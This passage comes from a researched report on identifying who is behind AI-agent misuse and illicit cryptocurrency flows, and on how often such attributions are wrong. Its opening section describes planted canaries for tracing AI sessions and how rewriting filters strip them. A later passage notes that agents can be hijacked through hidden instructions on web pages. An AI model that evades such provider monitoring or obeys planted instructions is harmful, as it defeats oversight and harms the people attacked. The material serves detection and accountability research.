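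The simplest canary is a random string. A police officer posing as a scam victim might mention an invented reference number, and the provider would then search for a session containing it. In the researchers' tests, this search found every string that reached the model intact. But a careful criminal can run a filter that rewrites everything before the model sees it. One filter that looked for canaries removed many of them, but a hacking agent using it solved 9% of test challenges, down from 46%.

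The researchers therefore also used semantic canaries, properties of a text's meaning or style such as an angry tone or the purpose of a web page. Many innocent conversations involve an angry person, so the investigator secretly picks a combination of properties. For conversations, they planted five properties from a list of 30, which gives 142,506 possible combinations. The provider reported a match if its software detected at least three of the five.

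The tests covered three kinds of agent: one that talks to people, one that collects web pages and one that hacks websites. They also included two filters. One rephrased everything without having the list of properties, and the other had the list and tried to change every property it found. For the web page and hacking agents, a match required four of the five properties.

| Material the agent read | Marked sessions found, no filter | After rephrasing | After targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
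|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking targets | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting worked very well on short conversations but badly on web pages, probably because a page repeats its purpose in its headings, menus and text. Planting nine properties instead of five helped the provider, which at one setting still found 84.7% of the rewritten conversations. At that setting, the filter also more than doubled the length of the messages and lost over a quarter of the names and numbers in them. A scammer may not find the filter worth using if it loses details such as the victim's name and bank.

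A criminal who knows the list could also have the agent ignore anything with too many of the properties. But ordinary conversations contain them too, so a strict version of this rule would have discarded 84% of unmarked conversations. The provider avoids that problem because it knows which combination to look for.

False matches are a bigger obstacle to naming one account. If 10,000 conversations were active during the search window, a rate of 1.5% would give about 150 wrong matches alongside the right one. At a stricter setting, six properties out of nine, the rate fell to 0.2%, or about 20 wrong matches, but the provider found only 79% of marked conversations. An investigator could repeat the process with a new combination and keep only the accounts that matched both times. If the errors were independent, the expected number of wrong accounts would fall to 10,000 × 0.002 × 0.002 = 0.04,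 but the chance of finding the right one would also fall, to 0.79 × 0.79, or about 62%. The errors may well not be independent, because someone whose conversations naturally contain many of the properties could match repeatedly.

The tests also differed from real use. The researchers generated the conversations with an AI model, built the hacking challenges themselves, and did not search a real provider's logs. They estimated the hacking agent's false matches from only 150 unmarked sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions may have been easier to detect because they were longer than the unmarked ones.

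An investigator also needs to reach the agent while it is still active. This is easy with a scam agent that answers messages, but the investigator can reach a hacking agent only if it visits a place where they have already left a canary.

Even a perfect match identifies only the account through which the agent reached the model. If the operator uses a relay, the account belongs to the relay. If an outsider has hijacked a company's agent by hiding instructions on a web page the agent read, the account belongs to the company, which may not know that its agent is attacking anyone.

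## Naming the person or organisation

A cluster of addresses or a banned AI account doesn't by itself show who operates it. Tracing firms find most names by transacting with the services they want to label, and police get customers' names from exchanges, which verify their customers' identities. AI companies verify far fewer of their customers, and even a verified name may belong to someone whose account was stolen.

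### Where tags come from

Merkle Science's *Unveiling the Black Box* (2023) describes how one tracing firm labels an exchange. An employee opens an account there, passes the identity check, asks for a deposit address and sends it a small amount of cryptocurrency. The exchange soon moves the coins to its hot wallet, the online wallet it uses for everyday payments, and the firm tags that wallet with the exchange's name. A test withdrawal also reveals a hot wallet, because the coins come straight from it. Software can then find the exchange's other deposit addresses by looking for ones that forward money to the same wallet.

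A test deposit can mislead when the exchange is nested, meaning that it trades through an account at a bigger exchange. The deposit ends up in the bigger exchange's hot wallet, and a firm that tagged this wallet with the smaller exchange's name would attach that name to every customer of the bigger one. Merkle Science therefore checks whether the wallet already has a tag and studies how the service operates before adding one.

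Firms also collect tags that other people have published. Some exchanges list their own addresses to prove they hold enough money to repay their customers. Block explorers, the websites where people look up transactions, label many well-known addresses, and Merkle Science copies these labels daily. Its staff also search public sources, much as Chainalysis searches leaks and court documents. Business partners and police forces send it addresses too, but it doesn't add those from the police until the investigation has finished, presumably to avoid tipping off a suspect.

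Merkle Science gives a reliability rating of 100% to addresses that exchanges supply and to its own test deposits at prominent exchanges, 99% to the explorer Etherscan, and 80% to the publications of investigative organisations. It doesn't explain how it arrived at these numbers, and at least one claim of perfect accuracy looks wrong. The company says it can identify the exchange BitMEX without error because all BitMEX addresses start with "3BMEX" or include "mex". But anyone can generate addresses until one starts with "3BMEX", which takes several million attempts, or a few minutes on an ordinary computer. About one in 6,000 ordinary Bitcoin addresses also contains "mex" by chance. If the company applied the rule literally to 100 million addresses, it would wrongly attribute about 16,000 of them to BitMEX.

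### How a wrong tag spreads

Each tag that Meiklejohn and colleagues collected in 2013 named about 1,700 addresses on average, so a wrong tag would have misnamed about that many, and far more in a cluster as large as that of Mt. Gox. Merkle Science warned, while advertising its own accuracy, that wrong attributions can lead to wrongful arrests.

Firms can limit the damage by labelling a single address separately from its cluster. In Merkle Science's example, an address inside the exchange Kraken's cluster has the owner tag "Kraken" and the user tag "scam". If software copied the scam tag to the whole cluster, it would label all of Kraken's customers as scammers.

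Errors can also spread between firms. Suppose two publications are each right about an address's owner 80% of the time. Both would be wrong 4% of the time if they worked independently, but 20% of the time if one copied the other. Tracing firms that copy labels from the same explorer will likewise agree whether or not the labels are right, so a bank that checks one firm's label against another's may learn very little.

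### Why exchanges matter most

Most tags name a business, but investigators usually want to identify a person. Exchanges can often provide a name because most people who steal or earn cryptocurrency eventually want to swap it for ordinary money, and most exchanges have to check their customers' identities.

An investigator who has traced coins to an exchange sends it the deposit address and a subpoena, a legal demand for records. The exchange looks up which customer it gave the address to, and can usually provide their name, a copy of their identity document, their bank details, and the times and IP addresses of their logins. Exchange records helped investigators name the man behind Bitcoin Fog. If the customer is a nested exchange, the investigator has to send it another request. The nested exchange may be in a country that ignores such requests, or may never have checked its customers'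 identities.

Criminals can also get accounts in other people's names. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking group that used bots to open accounts at exchanges and marketplaces, pass the identity checks, and store the accounts for later. The group also sent victims to fake verification pages that relayed everything to the real service. The victim completed a genuine identity check, and the thieves kept the logged-in session. An exchange that received a subpoena about such an account would name the victim as the account holder.

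### Matching clues from outside the ledger

In October 2022 the bankruptcy of Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender, put spreadsheets of its customers' names and transactions into the public court record. The spreadsheets left out the customers' addresses but included the date, currency and exact amount of each transaction, so anyone could look for the same amounts on the ledger.

Smirnov, Schmid and Victor, in *Pseudonymity at Risk* (2026), measured how well this kind of matching works on Ethereum. (Victor works for TRM Labs.) They started with all 216 million addresses active by the end of 2024, and counted how many still fitted after each clue. Knowing the day of one transaction typically left about 240,000 candidates, and knowing the hour left about 14,000. The exact amount of a transfer singled out one address 70% of the time, because amounts that aren't round, such as 1,263.417, are rarely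 repeated.

They then simulated the Celsius leak, without using the real names, by looking at payments into 11 known Celsius wallets.

| What the investigator knows about a deposit | Depositors singled out |
|---|---|
| Day | 0.01% |
| Currency | 0.09% |
| Exact amount | 74.98% |
| Day and exact amount | 84.83% |
| Day, currency and exact amount | 85.68% |

The 85.68% is the share of paying addresses that investigators could single out, and some of those addresses may not belong to customers. If Celsius collected deposits the way exchanges do, some were its own deposit addresses, and investigators would have to trace the money back another step. Some customers may also have paid directly from an exchange, in which case the address belongs to the exchange.

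Vague clues can also single someone out when combined. Among people who made at most 250 transactions in 2024, knowing ten dates on which someone had sent a payment was enough to do this 59% of the time. Combining clues helps less when they are correlated. For example, people who use one popular dollar stablecoin often use the other, so learning that someone uses both narrows the search less than it would if the two were unrelated.

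People reveal such clues in public. Smirnov and colleagues had an AI model read 10,000 posts about cryptocurrency on X from 2020 and 2021, and it found at least one usable clue in 24% of them. Almost half of the clues concerned which coins the writer held or had moved, though the model often disagreed with human readers about what kind of clue a post contained.

The method assumes that each person has one address and that every clue is true. A person who splits their savings among five addresses is harder to find. Someone who boasts about a purchase they never made could lead an investigator to a stranger who did make it, so a name from a court filing is much better evidence than one from a boast.

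### Who AI companies check

AI providers verify the identities of only a minority of their customers, depending on the model, the account's behaviour and, occasionally, the government's demands.

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for government identity documents in exchange for access to its more advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* sets out the current rules, which cover certain unnamed products, features and models. A business may have to supply its registration or tax number, and a person may have to photograph a physical identity document and take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. Customers who fail the check keep their existing access. OpenAI also occasionally asks ordinary users for identity documents to confirm that they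 are eligible for its services.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that an outside company, Persona, checks users' identities for "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities, but doesn't say which models these involve. Persona stores the documents and selfies, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to decide an appeal. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), rules that took effect on July 8 let a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged, but not banned, prove their identity as part of an appeal.

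The companies are stricter with models that are good at hacking. In April 2026 OpenAI added levels to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, letting users who passed more thorough checks use more capable tools. Those at the top level got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security-related requests. At the time, Anthropic was letting only about 40 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

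In June the US government began restricting who could use some new AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, a step the company called temporary. Anthropic had already taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after the government barred foreign nationals from using them. Removing the models for everyone was probably the only quick way to comply, since an email address and a payment card don't show a customer's nationality.

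These checks would make it more expensive to run thousands of accounts. If every account had needed a different person's document, the 25,000 fake accounts in the Alibaba campaign would have required documents from 25,000 people, or as many good forgeries. But a relay needs to pass the checks only once to serve all its users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reported that services giving other people direct access to OpenAI's models have needed the company's approval since November 20, 2026. Apps that only use a model for their own features don't need it. The rule gives OpenAI a reason to close an unapproved relay, but OpenAI still has to find the relay, and approving a relay doesn't by itself identify its users.

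### The customer and the user

A payment card or phone number identifies whoever the bank or telephone company has on file, who may not be the person using the AI. A company's card may pay for hundreds of employees. People can rent a phone number for a few minutes to receive a verification code. Anthropic's September report describes influence campaigns whose operators signed up with foreign phone numbers and connected through VPNs.

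Stolen access makes it harder to name the person responsible because the account records are genuine but identify the account's owner. One French-speaking political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, using software that switched between the keys to blend in with their owners' normal traffic. Another group sold what it called cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its buyers' requests to a different model, and stole the buyers' own Anthropic logins to sell to relays. Any of those buyers could have passed an identity check, in which case misuse through the stolen login would have appeared under the buyer's verified name.

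A user's conversations may identify them better than billing records do. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group as undergraduates studying computing at a university in Hunan. It knew that one had interned at the security company Sangfor and was interviewing for a hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic didn't explain how it learned this, but people often ask AI models for help with coursework and job applications. Conversations can also mislead, since anyone can type a false name or write an application for a friend.

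Outside investigators can confirm a person's identity. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic after a tip from INPACT, which runs the research project All Eyes on Wagner. The user was producing propaganda for a radio station founded, according to the project, by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. The project's reporting independently confirmed the identities of the people in the network.

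Naming an organisation may not show who it works for. Anthropic traced a group of about 70 linked news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The articles suggested that one or more clients had an interest in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but Anthropic could not confirm who had paid for them and found no evidence that a government had directed the work.

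### The November 2025 accusation against China

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic accused the Chinese state of sponsoring a hacking campaign. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the hackers used Claude Code, its coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The report attributes the campaign to "a Chinese state-sponsored group" without stating how confident Anthropic was. The phrase "high confidence" appears only in the company's blog post of the same title.

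Anthropic explained in detail how the attack worked but gave no reasons for naming China. It also left out indicators of compromise, which are traces such as IP addresses that possible victims can look for in their own records. It called the operation well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and listed its targets as technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. This description would fit several governments. The hackers relied mostly on free, publicly available tools, so there was little custom software to compare with earlier attacks.

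The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), which reprints a New York Times story, notes that Anthropic had not disclosed how it identified the hackers. According to FOX Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, no independent agency had yet confirmed the attribution. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, found many people in the security industry underwhelmed, but their complaint was about how unclear Claude's part in the attacks was, not about the attribution. A day later, Anthropic corrected its blog post, which had put the attack's speed at thousands of requests per second. It had meant thousands of requests in all, often several per second.

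A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman objected to "accusations made without evidence", and the embassy in Washington called the attribution "unfounded speculation". The denials are weak evidence that the attribution was wrong, because China would probably have denied it whether or not it was true. The complaint about missing evidence was fair, at least for what Anthropic had published. Anthropic told the authorities and some of the affected organisations what it had found, so a few people may have been able to check more.

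### The September 2026 wording on Russia

Anthropic was more careful ten months later, when it described a group of suspected Russian spies. It called its attribution "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard", a hacking group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. This time it gave reasons, reporting that one operator was a Russian speaker using the name "JackPoterz" and that the group mainly attacked Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, along with drone manufacturers.

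The best evidence came from attacks on hotel Wi-Fi. The group broke into at least three companies that run these networks and redirected guests' connections to its own servers, which tried to infect the guests' devices. Microsoft had described the same method in July. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reports that Microsoft had linked this activity to a branch of Midnight Blizzard. Martin also notes that Anthropic published indicators of compromise, unlike OpenAI in its similar reports.

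The attribution to the SVR depends on three claims from different sources.

| Claim | Who made it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Users of these Claude accounts attacked hotel Wi-Fi companies | Anthropic | Victims can search their records for the published indicators, but only Anthropic can see the accounts |
| The hotel attackers belong to Midnight Blizzard | Microsoft | Other security companies can compare the attacks with their own records of the group |
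| Midnight Blizzard works for the SVR | Western intelligence agencies | Very little, because most of the evidence is secret |

A hotel company that finds one of the published IP addresses in its logs has good evidence that Anthropic described a real attack, but the match gives no information about who Midnight Blizzard works for. Microsoft's findings support Anthropic's only to the extent that the two companies worked from separate evidence. If Anthropic simply adopted Microsoft's label because the methods matched, an error in Microsoft's attribution would make both attributions wrong.

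### What the confidence words mean

"Consistent with" means only that the evidence doesn't contradict an explanation, and the same evidence may fit others. Attacks on Ukrainian officials by a Russian speaker are much more likely if a Russian agency is responsible than if an ordinary criminal is (a high likelihood ratio), so they are decent evidence against the criminal. But Russia's military intelligence agency also spies on Ukraine, so the likelihood ratio between Russian agencies is close to 1, and the attacks do little to show which agency was responsible.

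"High confidence" is a strong phrase, but it is vaguer than it sounds. American intelligence agencies have a written standard in which "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%, while "high confidence" describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a conclusion. Anthropic didn't define the phrase in either of its November publications, so a reader can't tell whether the company thought its chance of being wrong was one in ten or one in a hundred.

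The phrase still commits Anthropic to a claim about who ran the campaign. If a government later showed that somebody else had run it, Anthropic could not say that it had only raised a possibility, as it could have if it had written "consistent with". The September wording therefore gave critics less to disprove, even though Anthropic had published more evidence for it.

Companies and governments also have to choose how to describe a state's relationship with the hackers. "State-sponsored" implies that the state supports them. "State-aligned" may mean only that they want the same things, which would be true of many volunteers. Anthropic didn't describe the Hunan students' group as state-sponsored, although the group collected foreign military documents of the kind that intelligence services want. Most of the group's hands-on break-ins were at organisations inside China, which would be odd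 targets for a Chinese spy agency but perhaps not for students building up their skills.

The US government made a narrower claim about China in September 2026, when the FBI, the National Security Agency and the country's cybersecurity agency issued a joint warning about companies that copy American AI models. According to AP's *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026), the agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai and said they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". If the agencies followed their own standard, "likely" meant a 55% to 80% chance that the Chinese government knew. The wording left open whether that government had ordered or paid for any of the copying.

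## Measuring how often attributions are wrong

Nobody can judge a phrase like "high confidence" without knowing how often the company using it is right. To find out, researchers need ground truth, meaning cases whose answer they know from another source. They have recently obtained some for blockchains from servers that police seized and from address lists that cryptocurrency companies must file with regulators. AI companies have a harder job because they look for a few offenders among a huge number of ordinary users. They also publish much less about their mistakes.

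### What to count

If a darknet market has 1,000 addresses and a tracing tool attributes 500 addresses to it, 495 of them correctly, the tool's coverage is 495 out of 1,000, or 49.5%. Its precision, the share of its labels that are right, is 495 out of 500, or 99%. Its false positive rate, the share of addresses outside the market that it wrongly labels, is about 5 in a billion if the ledger has a billion addresses.

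On a ledger that size, even a bad tool can have a tiny false positive rate. A tool with a rate of 0.01% would have wrongly attributed about 100,000 addresses to the market. But people also use "false positive rate" loosely for the share of a tool's labels that are wrong, and a tool that got only 0.01% of its labels wrong would be excellent. The percentage is therefore ambiguous unless its denominator is stated.

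Precision matters most to someone accused of buying drugs because they paid an address labelled as a drug market's. Investigators estimating the market's turnover and banks checking whether a customer ever paid the market need to know how many of its addresses the tool missed.

### Three seized services

Lubbertsen and colleagues at Delft University of Technology had the address records of the mixer BestMixer and two darknet markets, Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. They asked front-line investigators how investigators trace money, and chose three ways of scoring Chainalysis that matched this work. Address overlap compares Chainalysis's list of a service's addresses with the service's own list. The money flows measure covers payments in and out, and the address roles measure covers what each address was for.

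Measures of address overlap and payment coverage can give very different results. A market might take each deposit at a new address and pay all its sellers from one busy address. A tool that missed only the busy address would score almost perfectly on overlap but would show none of the payments to sellers. Lubbertsen and colleagues found that a tool must identify certain key addresses to achieve high coverage.

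Marrinan (2026), in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, gives rounded results for each service.

| Service | Real addresses that Chainalysis found | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| BestMixer | 25% | 0.01% |
| Hansa Market | 79% | 0.15% |
| Wall Street Market | 95% | 0.11% |

Marrinan lists the false positives without repeating the services' names, so the last column assumes they follow the same order. Marrinan also treats these figures as the share of the tool's data that was wrong. On that reading, when Chainalysis said an address belonged to one of these services, it was right at least 99.85% of the time.

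Coverage varied far more. Marrinan excuses the BestMixer result because mixers are designed to hide where money goes. That is fair, but a bank still has to decide what it means when its screening tool finds nothing. Suppose a bank thinks there is a 10% chance that a customer once paid BestMixer, and the tool finds no such payment. If the tool covers only a quarter of the mixer's addresses, it would miss three out of four such payments, so the probability falls only to about 8%. With the tool's coverage of Wall Street Market, the same result would reduce it to about 0.6%.

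Coverage also changed over time, so a trace that finds nothing one year may find something the next, and an investigator's report needs to record the date of the data. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), Chainalysis raised its estimate of illicit cryptocurrency activity in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion because it had identified more addresses in the year since its first estimate. The company calls its totals lower bounds.

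When Lubbertsen and colleagues added a second tracing company, they found that the results were hard to generalise. A police force that uses TRM Labs or Elliptic therefore can't assume that Chainalysis' scores apply to its own tool. Chainalysis said that the researchers had meant to test several companies but that only Chainalysis took part (Moen, 2025, *Chainalysis Blockchain Data Proven Highly Accurate by Independent Study*). The researchers may have got the second company's data without its help. Chainalysis deserves some credit for allowing the test.

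### The advertised figures

Chainalysis advertises a "~0.01% false positive rate and 95% illicit address coverage, independently validated". The two figures appear to come from different services. The 0.01% matches the results for BestMixer, where the tool missed three-quarters of the addresses, and the 95% matches those for Wall Street Market, where the false positive rate was 0.11%. An accurate summary would give a false positive rate of up to 0.15% and coverage of 25% to 95%.

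The difference between 0.01% and 0.11% hardly matters in practice, but the difference between 25% and 95% does. A bank that believed the advertisement would put far too much trust in a clean result for a mixer like BestMixer. Moen's article has the same fault, since it gives the best-case figure of 94.85% and omits the worst-case figure of 24.54%.

The advertisement still describes more evidence than Chainalysis had in 2023. That year, the company's head of investigations could not give a court any error rate for Reactor, according to the CoinDesk opinion column *Chainalysis Investigations Lead Is Unaware of Scientific Evidence the Surveillance Software Works* (2023).

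Chainalysis also says that exchanges and other customers send it thousands of their own addresses a day, and that these have never contradicted its data. Yet it missed 5% of the addresses of the seized service it covered best, so perhaps it counts only conflicting labels as contradictions, not addresses it had failed to label. Mixers and darknet markets don't volunteer their addresses, so this check doesn't cover them.

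### Was the test too easy?

MEXC's *Hazy Transparency* (2026), written by contributors to a court brief that criticised Chainalysis' tools, points out that police had seized all three services long before the study and that tracing firms already knew them well. Statisticians call this in-sample testing, because the model's builders could have used the same data that the test later scored. A model usually does worse on cases its builders have never seen.

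Prior knowledge of the seized records probably doesn't explain much of the BestMixer result, though the objection is reasonable. If Chainalysis had copied those records into its database, it would have found nearly all of the mixer's addresses rather than a quarter of them. Prior knowledge could have helped more with Wall Street Market. Police could settle the matter the next time they seize a market by comparing its records with what the tool showed the day before the raid.

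The critics also tested the co-spend heuristic on transactions from the mixer Tornado Cash. They rewrote the transactions in Bitcoin's format, so that ten deposits followed by ten withdrawals became one transaction with ten inputs and ten outputs. In each of ten Tornado Cash pools, the false positive rate was at least 7%, and the heuristic missed at least 18% of the addresses it should have found. In four pools, both rates were over 50%.

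The critics admit that their test was harsh, and the result was almost inevitable because they had built the transactions from many people's deposits. These transactions imitate real CoinJoins, which Chainalysis can skip. The critics also describe the Delft study as a test of co-spend, but it covered Chainalysis' whole product, including its extra rules for individual services. Their better point is that an investigator who comes across a new service may not know whether co-spend works on it.

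### The co-spend heuristic on its own

Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, tested co-spend without any of the extra rules. Their ground truth came from European cryptocurrency companies that are legally required to report the addresses they control. Austria has such a rule, and *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026) describes its register, which lists each company's addresses under a pseudonym and contains no customer information.

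Müller and colleagues scored the heuristic on nine metrics, and the verdict depended on which addresses they counted.

| Addresses counted | Precision | Recall (coverage) |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that companies had reported | No two companies merged | 0.71 |
| Everything in the clusters | 0.36 | 0.44 |

A hypothetical example shows how one clustering can produce both rows. Exchange A reports 1,000 addresses and exchange B reports 10. The co-spend heuristic puts 850 of A's addresses in one cluster and leaves A's other 150 and all 10 of B's unclustered.

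The 0.71 is the share of same-company pairs of addresses that the heuristic joined. Company A's 1,000 addresses make 499,500 pairs, and the heuristic joins 360,825 of them, or 72%. Company B's 10 addresses make only 45 pairs, and the heuristic joins none. The combined figure is still 72%, but the average would be 36% if each company counted equally. Müller and colleagues report that one large service was responsible for their good result and that the heuristic failed almost completely on some others.

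Precision changes because a test restricted to reported addresses ignores the unreported ones in a cluster. If A's cluster also contains 1,510 addresses that no company reported, such a test makes the cluster look as if it belongs purely to A. When those addresses are included, A's reported addresses make up only 850 of 2,360, or 36%.

The unreported addresses may not all be mistakes. A could have left some of its own out of its report, and the study of Austria's register notes that the register is only as complete as the companies' disclosures. Others could belong to a foreign exchange, to customers, or to a custody firm that holds coins for several businesses. In the example, the true precision could be anywhere from 36% to 100%, and the ledger can't narrow that range.

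The full-cluster figures are still closer to what an investigator needs. Police usually have an address that nobody has reported, see that it falls in A's cluster, and want to know whether it belongs to A. They rarely need to know whether the heuristic confuses two registered exchanges. The metric that makes the heuristic look better leaves out unreported addresses. Müller and colleagues warn prosecutors and judges to allow for these differences when using a cluster to justify suspicion, seize money or prove guilt.

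The two studies don't contradict each other, because the Delft researchers tested a commercial product on criminal services, while Müller and colleagues tested a single rule on legal companies. Chainalysis' extra rules may explain some of the gap between the results, but the services also differed, so nobody can say how much.

According to PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Proposes Standards for Tracing Blockchain Transactions*, Chainalysis said in June 2026 that a "cluster" combines three operations, each with its own kinds of error and its own consequences when wrong. It proposed separating claims about structure from attribution based on intelligence. The proposal is sensible, and the differences between the operations are a reason to distrust any single error rate, including the one Chainalysis advertises.

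Neither study can show how often firms put the wrong name on an obscure service. The Delft researchers tested services that the industry already knew well, so their names were unlikely to be wrong. Someone could also plant a false tag, as *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) warned. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) has called for rigorous statistical evaluation of blockchain intelligence, and wants whoever relies on the evidence to prove that it meets the standard.

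### A few offenders among a billion users

The Delft study began with three services known to be criminal. An AI provider that scans all its customers for misuse begins with a population that is almost entirely innocent, so even a very good detector can have low precision.

Suppose a provider has 1 billion users and 1 in 100,000 of them, or 10,000 people, is malicious. (Nobody knows the real share.) If its detector catches 99% of malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 9,900 malicious users and about 1,000,000 innocent ones. Roughly 99 out of every 100 people it flags will be innocent.

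The general formula is

precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

where *b* is the base rate (the share of users who are malicious), *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate. The base rate makes an enormous difference. Marrinan notes that tracing firms now put illicit activity at just over 1% of all cryptocurrency activity. If 1 payment in 100 were illicit, the same detector would be right about 91% of the time, compared with 1% for the AI provider.

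Even catching every offender would barely help the provider, because it would add only 100 correct flags. For half of its flags to be correct, the provider would have to cut its false positive rate a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000.

The provider could also have people review the flags. At five minutes each, a million flags would take about 42 people a year. If the reviewers wrongly confirmed 1% of the innocent cases, the provider would still ban about 10,000 innocent users along with at most 9,900 malicious ones.

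Precision is much higher when the search starts from an incident. If a phishing email narrows the search to 1,000 accounts, one of which was used to write it, the same detector would flag about one innocent account along with the right one, a precision of about 50%. A second independent clue could then separate the two. Other things being equal, an attribution that began with a victim's report is therefore more trustworthy than one that began with a sweep of all users.

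### What AI providers publish

Anthropic publishes counts of the accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it reverses. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish the share of its bans that were mistaken, an error rate for the rules it uses to link accounts, or an outside audit of its attributions. Their threat reports describe investigations that produced findings, so readers can't tell how many investigations identified the wrong people.

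Anthropic has published how often some of its safety filters block harmless requests, so measuring errors is clearly possible. But when a filter makes a mistake, a customer loses one answer, and the filter's error rate does not show how often the company wrongly decides that two accounts belong to the same hacker.

Appeal data are a poor substitute for an error rate. If a provider bans 1 million accounts, receives 50,000 appeals and reverses 2,000 bans, the reversals are 4% of the appeals and 0.2% of the bans. The 0.2% is probably too low, because many people who lose an account by mistake will switch to another company's model instead of appealing. The 4% may overstate the error rate across all bans, because innocent people have more reason to appeal. Reviewers can also decide appeals wrongly.

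A provider could estimate its error rate better by picking 1,000 bans at random and having a second team judge them without seeing the first team's reasoning. If the second team found 20 mistakes, the error rate would be about 2%, give or take one percentage point. This would take a few weeks, and the provider could publish the result without revealing anything about its methods or its users.

Appeals also address only whether an account broke the rules. A banned user who did write malware cannot contest the provider's decision to link them to 15 other accounts, or to a foreign intelligence service, and may never learn of it.

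### What could replace the seized servers

A provider can most easily get ground truth from its own verified customers. If a company has 500 employees whose accounts the provider already knows belong together, the provider could hide that fact from its linking software, run the software, and count how many of the 500 it groups together and how many strangers it adds. As with the test on reported addresses, the result would be misleading if the provider checked only the known accounts and ignored the unknown ones that the software had added. The test would probably overstate coverage, because honest employees don't disguise their connections. But it would be a good test of false matches, since most of the people a bad rule harms are also honest customers.

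Red-team accounts would be better for measuring coverage. A provider could hire outsiders to pose as criminals, in perhaps 20 teams with 50 accounts each, using VPNs, virtual cards and relays. Its investigators wouldn't know which accounts were fake. The provider would then count how many of each team's accounts the investigators had linked, and check whether they had mistaken different teams for one. The outsiders should design the disguises themselves, or the test would be in-sample again.

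Tests with planted accounts are a poor way to measure rare mistakes. If investigators examine 300 innocent accounts and wrongly link none, the true error rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate they would make no mistakes in 300 accounts 5% of the time. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, they would need to examine about 300,000 innocent accounts without an error, and only real customers can supply that many.

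A seized relay would be the nearest equivalent to BestMixer's server. Its billing records could show which requests came from which person, and a researcher could compare them with the provider's own grouping. A suspect's laptop might similarly contain the keys and passwords to all of their accounts. The provider would have to save its grouping at the time, before deleting the logs.

However, police mostly catch careless people, whose accounts are easier to link. If the provider's attribution led the police to the suspect, counting only convictions would also make the provider look more accurate than it is, because a wrong attribution is less likely to end in a conviction. Confessions can reveal accounts that the provider missed, but a defendant who wants a shorter sentence may admit to too much or too little.

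Ground truth is scarcest for claims that a state directed an operation. Confirming such a claim would take something like a defector's testimony, leaked payroll records or intercepted orders, and governments that have such evidence usually keep it secret.

Finally, two AI providers could compare their lists of identified operators to estimate how many they have missed. Suppose one has identified 40 operators who use both companies' models, the other has identified 50, and 20 are on both lists. The first provider found 20 of the second's 50, so its coverage is roughly 40%, and the true number of such operators is about 100. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked ones in the next catch.

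The estimate assumes that the two companies searched independently. If both had caught mainly the most obvious offenders, or had tipped each other off, 35 operators might be on both lists, and the first provider's coverage would appear to be 70%. For instance, the influence operation that OpenAI recognised from Anthropic's report couldn't count towards the overlap. Each company would have to write down its conclusions before seeing the other's.

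## Working with police, governments and other companies

Exchanges buy tracing software largely because the law requires them to look for and report suspicious transactions. AI companies have no such general duty and mostly decide for themselves what to tell the police and each other. One such decision came under scrutiny after a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026.

### The laws behind the market

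The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires financial institutions to help the government detect money laundering. In March 2013 FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, announced that the act also applied to companies that exchange virtual currency. An American exchange therefore has to verify its customers' identities, monitor their transactions, and file a suspicious activity report on any transaction of $2,000 or more that looks connected to crime. It normally has 30 days to file, and it is not allowed to tell the customer.

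Sanctions law is stricter, because the Treasury can fine an exchange for handling a sanctioned person's money even if the exchange didn't know whose it was. In November 2018 the Treasury put Bitcoin addresses on its sanctions list for the first time, in the entries for two Iranians accused of changing ransom payments into rials. The list includes only the addresses the Treasury knows about, so an exchange that wants to avoid a fine needs someone to find the rest of the cluster, a service that tracing firms sell.

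Ignoring these duties can be expensive. In November 2023 Binance agreed to pay the US government $4.3 billion, and FinCEN found that it had failed to report more than 100,000 suspicious transactions. An exchange that blocks an innocent customer usually loses only that customer, so it has good reason to be too cautious.

### Police as customers

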